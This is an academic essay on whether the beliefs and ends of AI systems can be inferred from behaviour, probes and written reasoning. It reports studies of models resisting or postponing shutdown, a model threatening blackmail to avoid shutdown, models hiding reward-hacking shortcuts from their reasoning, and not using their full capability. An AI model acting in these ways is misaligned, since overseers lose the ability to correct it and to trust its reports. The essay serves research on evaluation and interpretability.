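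The most useful observations come from settings where part of the change has already happened. Suppose the hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, 40 per cent of the original patients have good blood pressure, and half of the patients with good blood pressure and half of those without it already follow the diet. Only 20 per cent then match the new setting in both respects. If the observer can also watch the system on a ward where everyone follows the diet, and the diet does not affect blood pressure, 40 per cent of the patients there match. The share of patients about whom the system could believe anything falls from 80 per cent to 60. Such observations never widen the limits, and they help because, like a few misplaced coins in CoinRun, they include cases where the competing hypotheses disagree.

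Knowledge of causes can replace some of these observations. If the system knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, it could use the patients with good blood pressure as a guide to the rest. B works for all the patients with good blood pressure and A for only half of them, so the observer could predict that the system would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues say that an AI system's view of how fair or harmful its decisions are "can provably not be inferred from observing its behaviour alone". They count a decision as fair to someone if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another sex. Suppose that 70 per cent of the women who receive a treatment recover. The system could believe that if these women had been men, all of them would have recovered, or none, or exactly 70 per cent. The data can never exclude the last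 belief, so nobody can show from behaviour that the system thinks it is being unfair, or that it thinks it is being even roughly fair.

The claim is too strong for harm, as the paper's theorem on harm shows. In that theorem, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better with a standard alternative. If the treatment works for 60 per cent of patients, it can have harmed at most the other 40 per cent, and a grounded system must believe this too. An observer can therefore put limits on how much harm the system believes it is doing, although the limits may be wide.

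Unlike Bellot and colleagues, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use what an AI system says about its own beliefs, and in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* they report considerable success at prediction. They gave language models hundreds of cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of deception was the secret werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others calling for a decision. For instance, they might tell a model that missing a case of the disease is twice as bad as a needless test, so that it should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above a third. They might also offer it a bet with the same threshold.

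They then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number, the model's degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. Even for a type of question and an area not used to fit the method, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

This is good evidence that a belief inferred from some of a model's answers can predict others. But the researchers told the models what to aim for, so they did not have to infer a goal as well. The patient also stayed the same across questions, and nobody asked what the model would do if a second drug had changed her blood pressure.

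## What do the choices of language models show about what they want?

Smolin and Wilder told their models what to aim for, but a model may not try very hard to reach a goal it is given. If it does badly, it may lack the ability or may not be using it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a model's limits rather than the lack of a goal. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed does not distinguish between these explanations, because it captures only how well a goal predicts what the model does.

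Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first estimate what a model can do and then ask how much of that ability it uses. Their score is

(actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result of full effort − result of acting at random).

A model that does as well as it can scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

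The researchers tested models with simulated toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It isn't told their heights, but it can measure them any number of times, with a typical error of a tenth of the height. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the largest estimated heights.

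Two blocks chosen at random from a set of five make a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 17 but averages only 16. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A second model also averages 16, but it measures so badly that it could not average more, so it scores 1.

In other tasks the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build those towers while random errors and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was too small to be sure it was real. Every model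 measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

A person who did that would look practically irrational, or at least lazy. Everitt and colleagues considered more innocent explanations, but the length of the conversation did not cause the drop in effort, and the models nearly always understood how to approach the larger task. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of.

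However, the score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once might be serving that goal very well. A low score therefore shows that a model did not do all it could for the goal in the prompt, but not that it failed by a standard of its own.

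### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models prefer when nobody has given them a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each of 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

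The answers varied, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each event an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) ÷ √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also looked for circular preferences like Maurice's. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three events would form a circle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles more closely in line with the chances of each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

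Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

The researchers calculated the ratio of ten to one from a curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers about different numbers of lives; they did not ask the model for a rate of exchange. On this curve, the utility of saving *N* people is *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for two countries, the rate of exchange between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. If *a* is 0.1, so that the model's answers hardly depend on how many people it saves, a difference of only 0.23 in *b* produces a ratio of ten to one. A large ratio may therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it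 slightly favours one and is not very sensitive to numbers.

### Wording, order and habit

A small change to a question can change a language model's answer, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that the models have preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and burying the questions in long software logs. The resulting preference rankings correlated strongly with the originals. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on one wording, at least for those two models, but every variation still forced a choice between two described events.

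The order of the options had more effect. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two events, it tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as the only way the models could express indifference, so they average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. The resulting utilities predict other answers considerably better.

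This is a reasonable way to interpret the habit, but the answers are also consistent with another. A theorist could say that "a parrot, labelled A" and "a parrot, labelled B" are different options, and that GPT-4o likes things labelled A. Hardly anyone would accept this, but Broome's argument implies that we can call GPT-4o's preferences coherent only after deciding that the label does not matter.

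Naming the values at stake can also change a model's choice. In a test from *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), models chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, then chose again after reading which values supported each action. Larger models and models that had been through alignment training generally stuck to their first choice more often, although training did not have this effect on one Llama model.

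### What models say and what they do

Economists often distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the difference between the two. But a model that decides what to do in a scenario is still only answering a question, so its "revealed" preference may be just another stated one.

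Mazeika and colleagues say they relied mainly on stated preferences. They also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. More than 60 per cent of the time, the largest models named the option to which the researchers had assigned the highest utility. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but a model's ranking can still fail to predict its answer in a substantial minority of cases.

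We can learn more when a model can act as well as talk. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept being shut down or whether to report its own mistake. The agent has simulated tools for carrying out its decision. Two other language models judge the conversation, and fixed rules check the record of the agent's tool use.

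In 26.4 per cent of the runs, the agents resisted, delayed or undermined the outcome the person needed. Zhang and colleagues count this as self-preservation. In 43 per cent of those runs, someone reading only the conversation would have concluded that the agent was complying, but it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

We can't infer what an agent wants from a broken promise, though. Someone who promises to post a letter and doesn't may have changed his mind, forgotten, or never meant to post it. Zhang and colleagues exclude agents that do poor work throughout, but an otherwise competent agent can still miss a step. They define self-preservation by what an agent does, "whatever its reason", and make no claim about intent.

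### A dispute about shutdown

In September 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown to keep working. Thorstad (2026) summarises the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would cause it to be shut down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

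A model that cared only about finishing the problems the researchers had set would have had reason to resist shutdown, so the resistance is not clear evidence that the models wanted to survive. When the researchers also told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they told it to allow shutdown even if that interfered with its work, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

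Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the original instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to hand in its answers early. The model complied in 7 per cent of runs at first, and in 84 per cent when they warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. When they also told it that complying took priority over everything else and explained how to do it, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. As Thorstad reports, resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced.

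BlueDot, which runs training projects in AI safety, published a small replication with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs when its instructions included a request to allow it, and in none of 100 runs with the clarified instructions. The second result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

In a further test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked the models to shut down only after they had finished the problems, and all of them always complied. The test helps to show whether a model pursues survival for its own sake or as a means of finishing its work. The table shows what we would expect four simple models to do if each does what best serves its goal.

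| What the model is after | Shutdown before it finishes | Shutdown before it finishes, with clear priority | Shutdown after it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival above all | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Finishing the task above all | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Whatever the user wants most | May resist | Complies | Complies |
| Whatever the user wants most, and survival if the user has no clear wish | Likely to resist | Complies | Complies |

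The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are evidence against the first two rows but do not distinguish between the last two. If a woman always chooses bread over milk, we can infer that she prefers bread, but not that she has no desire for milk. Similarly, a model that follows clear instructions might still have a weaker preference for staying in operation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and argue only that the setting is too sensitive to instructions to provide much evidence of such a preference.

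One of the researchers who ran the original tests replied that they had never claimed to find a wish to survive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. The researcher added that telling the models to prioritise shutdown had not stopped every model they tested from resisting, and that anyone who searches long enough can find instructions that remove a particular behaviour. So the two teams disagreed less about the models' motives than many readers thought.

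The results leave open how worrying a drive to complete tasks would be. An agent that avoids shutdown only to finish one task may do the same for other tasks. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have goals that conflict with staying in operation, such as respecting what people want. He adds that the experiments used only one kind of task, that the maths problems involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but they don't show that later models would stop when asked.

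### What later models did

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models by inserting a request to stop into records of agents working on programming tasks. A model might have good reason to doubt such a request, since anyone could have planted it, so the researchers gave the models a way to check whether it came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with software developers.

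They also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models could not check the request. In a third set, they hid requests in files that the models read while working, and the right response was to keep working. The table gives results for five of the models on the set of tasks with the most resistance.

| Model | Did not stop, and could check | Did not stop, and could not check | Stopped for a planted request |
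|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Taken together, the three columns of figures suggest that Anthropic's Fable 5 was warier than Gemini 3.1 Pro about who was asking it to stop. On these tasks, Fable 5 always stopped when it could check a request, and it ignored nearly all the planted requests, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed those too. From the second column alone, we might conclude that Fable 5 was much less willing to stop, mistaking suspicion for a desire to keep going because we had left out what the models believed about the request. The comparison is imperfect because the tests with a check also reminded the models that they could use it.

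Suspicion doesn't explain every failure to stop. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent came after the model had checked the request and received confirmation that it was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3, for instance, confirmed a request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". A wish to survive is not among the common reasons that Biyani and colleagues list separately. But the models gave no explanation for about half the failures on one set of tasks, and the researchers warn that a stated reason does not establish a motive. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' conversations, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing, much as the shopper in Anscombe's example picked up margarine instead of butter.

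The setting can make a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop in about 1 per cent or fewer of these tests when it could check the request, but in *SurvAIval*, Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 64 per cent of its runs, the highest rate of any model they tested. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4 per cent. Part of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two results arises because *SurvAIval* counts arguing against a shutdown as self-preservation. In its scenarios, the agent is also often told that something serious will happen to it and left to make the decision itself.

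Zhang and colleagues varied those features one at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. This could mean that the agents cared about their own fate, but deletion would also prevent them from finishing their work. The reasons the agents gave help a little to separate these explanations. Only lowering the stakes reduced self-preservation in which agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced self-preservation in which they cited the task. We would not expect this difference if the agents cared only about the task, unless they were saying what an agent in that situation might be expected to say.

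Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of concern for others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. A model's wish for its own survival would not by itself explain this behaviour.

### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s, researchers studied whether apes could master human language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare that work with recent research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their subjects, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge people who study AI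 systems to avoid the same mistakes.

In a well-known anecdote from AI research, a version of Claude 4 threatened, in a fictional scenario, to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The anecdote shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it does or why. Later studies partly address this limitation. Biyani and colleagues report rates over thousands of runs, and they include planted requests that would expose a model that simply obeys everything.

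The lack of theory is harder to fix. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and judges the evidence weakly positive, but notes that the models might have been playing a role or following instructions. To test either explanation, we need a prediction that would hold if it were true but not if the models genuinely wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had such a prediction when they moved the shutdown to the end of the task.

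### Do language models have desires?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have desires at all. They think there is good evidence that the models represent the world, but they are less sure that the models are disposed to act in ways that desires would explain. If the models do have such dispositions, Davidson's and Dennett's accounts would count them as having desires.

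Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a language model cannot act because it only produces text. They reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could communicate only by text could still have desires. They also point to experiments in which models played games about dividing money. One version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the recipient, which suggests that it took the other player's position into account.

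Goldstein and Levinstein take a different objection more seriously. Murray Shanahan and others observe that a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as taking various means to a single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another is writing. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says differs from what it believes.

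If each run is a separate agent, as the first reply holds, then when o4-mini resists shutdown in 15 runs out of 100, 15 agents resisted and 85 did not. The result would not show that a single agent has a weak or intermittent wish to continue. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues calculated would likewise describe a population of thousands of agents, each of which answered a question and then ceased to exist. That population would be remarkably consistent, but its members all come from the same model.

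The second reply, that a model is trying to please the user, could be made to fit almost any behaviour. If the model argues, we can say it thinks the user enjoys an argument, and if it gives in, we can say it thinks the user wants agreement. To make the claim testable, we have to say in advance what would please the user. If a model confirms a genuine request to stop but carries on working, that is some evidence against the claim. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the behavioural evidence is not decisive, and call for more research on how stable models' strategies are when prompts change.

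### Characters and the models that play them

On another view, associated with Shanahan, a language model is best understood as playing characters. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can continue a story about a detective or a frightened robot in a way that suits the character. If the robot pleads for its life, that is no more evidence that the model wants to live than playing Macbeth is evidence that an actor wants to be king.

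A language model can rank events on behalf of a character, so an orderly ranking doesn't show that the preferences are its own. Mazeika and colleagues provide an example, although they didn't intend it as one. They told a model that it was a particular American politician and asked it the usual questions about its preferences. The preferences it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. Nobody would say that the model itself had all these politicians' preferences. The helpful assistant that answers when nobody specifies a character may be another character that the developers wrote.

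The view that language models play characters can explain why agents talk more about their own fate when they face deletion, since characters in stories do the same. But it could too easily be used to dismiss every unwelcome result as a performance. We can learn what an actor wants from his life offstage, but we have no comparable record of a language model out of character. If a model pursued the same end in every role we gave it, even roles that the end did not suit, it would be more natural to attribute the end to the model than to the characters.

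The distinction between wanting something and playing a character who wants it also matters less for safety than for psychology. Zhang and colleagues, citing Shanahan, point out that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm once it has tools. Similarly, the man in Anscombe's example who pumps poisoned water into a house says he is only doing his job, but the water still poisons the people inside.

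## Does looking inside an agent settle its ends?

We cannot observe a language model when it has no audience, but we can look inside it. Nobody can look inside Howard's head at the clinic to see whether he still wants a long life, whereas anyone with a copy of a language model can save every number it computes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If two explanations fit everything a model does, perhaps only one fits what happens inside it.

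### A map inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. They made 300 square grids with varying numbers of walls and told the model to reach a goal square, one step at a time. They showed it the whole grid as text, because even a much stronger model retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen when part of a grid was hidden.

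The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. On the smallest grids (7 squares across), 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, and on the largest (15 squares across), 79 per cent were. In the most maze-like grids the figure was 67 per cent. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model did worse on harder grids but not on grids that only looked different, as we would expect if it were trying to reach the goal with limited skill.

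They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict what each square contains from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The best kind of probe identified up to 76 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler kind on grids of the same size. The better probe usually found the goal and the model's position, though it often marked neighbouring squares as well, and it was less reliable at identifying walls. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for the goal or the model's position was off by less than two squares on average.

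A map like this could help us distinguish a false belief from a failure to act on an end. Suppose the goal is three squares above the model, but its map shows the goal three squares up and one to the left. If the model steps left, it wastes a move, but the step makes sense given its map, just as drinking from the bottle makes sense to someone who thinks it contains gin. The researchers found that 82.5 per cent of the model's actual moves were among the best moves on its decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were correct on the decoded map.

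On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many moves would fit even an inaccurate map by chance. About 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded map, which suggests that the model represented more about the grid than the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues think the probe loses information by choosing a single square for the goal when the model's representation is blurred. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Some improvement was to be expected, though, because extra candidates give a move more ways to count as sensible.

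Another set of probes was designed to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best of these probes predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned about the task and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. That is some evidence of a plan, but random guessing is a low bar, because a probe that detected only that the goal was straight ahead could predict "up" five times and often be right.

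The largest gap in the evidence is whether the map that the probes read affects the model's choices. A shopper may have a list in his pocket but be shopping from memory. Reading the list would tell us what he means to buy, but if we crossed out "butter" and wrote "margarine", he would still come home with butter. The researchers ran a similar test by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where it read the grid or just before it gave its move. So the information was available where the probes found it, but the experiment did not show that the model was using it there.

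### The key with no door

In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues put a locked door across the route, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. They then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The second percentage covers only the model's non-optimal moves, which were about 3 per cent of the total, so moves that strayed towards the key made up roughly 2 per cent of all moves. Some of these would have gone the same way without the key. In a third maze, where two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. Since taking the key did not lengthen the route, an agent pursuing only the goal could have done the same. To measure the key's effect,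 we would need to know how often the model took that route when there was no key.

Still, the model did sometimes go out of its way for a useless key, and there are at least three explanations. It may have mistakenly assumed that there was a door somewhere, because the instructions explained the symbols for keys and doors. It may have had a second end, collecting keys, which it usually gave up for the first. Or it may have had a habit of moving towards keys without wanting them for anything. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress this association in favour of the task. That could describe either a habit or a weak second end.

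More behavioural experiments could narrow this down. If the model was mistaken, telling it that the key opened nothing should correct the mistake. If it wanted keys, it should still make an effort to get one after being told, such as going round a new wall, and it might fetch one after reaching the goal. A habit might persist after the model was told but disappear when a different symbol stood for the key. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected useless keys, but in that case the researchers knew that its training had rewarded it for using them.

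The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they could label a square only as the model's position, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. A probe for doors might help. If it showed a door where there was none, the detour would look like a mistake. An accurate map would make a mistake about the grid less likely, but we would still have to choose between a habit and a second end.

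### Can a classifier recognise a goal?

The probes for the map tested for a goal that the researchers had specified. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted to detect whether a system has goals at all, without identifying them. To exclude contrived rewards like the twitching robot's, they looked for policies that score nearly as high as possible on *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations.

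They generate two piles of policies. For the first pile, they choose a few rewards at random and work out a policy that earns as much as it can. For the second, they choose the actions themselves at random. A classifier then learns to tell which pile a policy came from. If the piles are equally large and the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the first, its score for goal-directedness is

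*p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

A policy scores 4 if the classifier puts it in the first pile with probability 0.8, meaning it is four times as likely to have come from pursuing some sparse reward as from choosing actions at random.

In small artificial worlds with ten situations each, the best clue to whether a policy pursued rewards was whether it ever stayed where it was. Policies that pursued rewards stayed put less often than random ones, and they also kept more options open. This clue would rightly count against a robot that twitches on the spot, but it would also wrongly count against an agent that stays put because it is already where it wants to be, such as a cat on a warm chair.

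Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to the activations of language models. They trained some copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on every token (a word or part of a word) in solutions to mathematics problems, and other copies on only one or ten tokens from each solution, chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the activations of copies given sparse feedback from those of copies given dense feedback. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, ranking those trained on one token per solution as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all.

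It is doubtful that this classifier detects goals. In the artificial worlds, a sparse reward may lie many steps away, so an agent has to act now for the sake of something later. The language models had to predict the next token whether feedback was sparse or dense. If the token that receives feedback is chosen at random, both kinds of feedback favour the same predictions on average, though sparse feedback is noisier. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise how much feedback a model received. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that an agent had a goal, not what the goal was.

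One of Rajcic and Søgaard's more general objections to looking for goals inside a system is that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, as a mouse and a robot might when both look for cheese. A classifier trained on some systems may therefore fail on others. Xu and Rivera partly avoid this problem because their models all began as copies of one model. But a classifier that works only on models closely related to those it was trained on would be of limited use.

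Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network is in use) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly. But the classifier's failure does not show that the weights lack this information. The weights determine how a network sorts examples, and anyone could find out which task it had learned by giving it some examples to sort.

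Another of their objections is that part of an agent's goal may lie outside it. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. Someone who looked inside the mouse would find "yellow" but nothing about cheese. This seems to me as much an argument for looking inside as against it. As long as everything yellow in the maze is cheese, the mouse behaves like one that is after cheese. By looking inside, we could learn that it tracks only colour and so might run towards other yellow things, such as a lemon.

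### Models with planted secrets

These methods are hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. One solution is to test them on models with known, implanted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that would worry a developer, such as deferring to users to please them or opposing the regulation of AI. Researchers can give the models to an investigator who does not know which is which, and count how often a method finds the behaviour.

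This is a fair way to compare investigators who only question a model with those who also examine its activations. An investigator who had the list of 14 behaviours would have an easier job, since a random guess would be right about once in 14 tries, but no such list exists for a real-world model.

However, the planted answer is a behaviour, and a model can have a behaviour without having the corresponding end. A model trained to oppose regulation may have less regulation as an end, or it may only have a habit of arguing against it. An investigator who reports that the model opposes regulation has found what was planted in either case. To distinguish the two, it would help to know, for example, whether the model would hide its opinion when that was the better way to prevent a new law. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ends that a model acquires by accident during ordinary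 training.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, and it often includes what looks like a statement of intent. Before relying on it, we need to know whether the model writes down what it is doing. Google accidentally discovered one way to make this reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was mistakenly applied to a model's reasoning.

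Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Google did not release any model from this run. Over the course of training, the model used 61 per cent fewer words related to shortcuts, but its solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of them. The share of shortcuts it took but failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

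Suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned 89 and omitted 11 at the start, and mentioned 80 and omitted about 46 at the end. An observer who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have thought the problem was shrinking slightly, even though the total had risen by about a quarter.

One run and a comparison are not enough to establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can change what it writes about an action while still taking the action. The model need not have planned to deceive, since the penalty could have made it less likely to write certain words whatever its goal was. Early in the run, before the penalty had much effect, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was then quite good evidence of what it was doing. Dragan and Popa use the example to explain why Google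 does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may be misleading even if training does not target it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some open models learned to cheat on their tasks while writing reasoning about actually solving them. This happened when training penalized them for drifting too far from the original model's output. One possible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so a model could reduce the penalty by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Korsgaard's addict does something similar when he takes the drug and then sincerely gives a respectable reason for it.

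Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist. A model with more control over its reasoning could more easily leave things out, although a high score does not show that it does.

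### What makes an internal state a desire?

Even if perfect probes let us read everything a model represented, we would still have to work out which of its representations were ends. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal. Both states involve the idea of a war, so finding that idea does not tell us which attitude the system takes to it. The probes that found the goal square have the same limitation, because a model that had to avoid that square would also need to represent its location.

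Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that records all of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He notes that existing work has concentrated on belief and knowledge, so recording a system's ends is the least developed part of the project.

He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are not, and suggests that a neural network encodes the first kind in its activations and the second in its weights. Sinhababu needs a similar distinction between a desire's momentary force and its lasting strength. Someone who could read only activations would notice a smoker's craving in a smoky bar, but might miss his lasting desire to quit. Arghal and colleagues used methods that read activations, and nobody has an equally good way to read attitudes from weights.

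Whether a state is a belief or a desire depends on its role in the system. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which may not have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Inside the thermostat there are just two numbers. We call 60 the reading because it changes to match the room, and 70 the goal because the thermostat runs the heating until the room matches it. The shopper's list and the detective's list in Anscombe's example differ in the same way.

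Functionalists answer that a state is a desire because of what it does. On this view, an agent can have an end that it is not actually pursuing. If a thermostat is set to 70 but the boiler breaks, the room stays at 60, and an observer who inferred the goal from the results might conclude that the goal was 60. Someone who opened the thermostat would find it still set to 70. A functionalist can count 70 as the thermostat's goal because of what the setting does when the rest of the system works. Lewis reasoned in the same way about a defective calculator that still has a number in its register.

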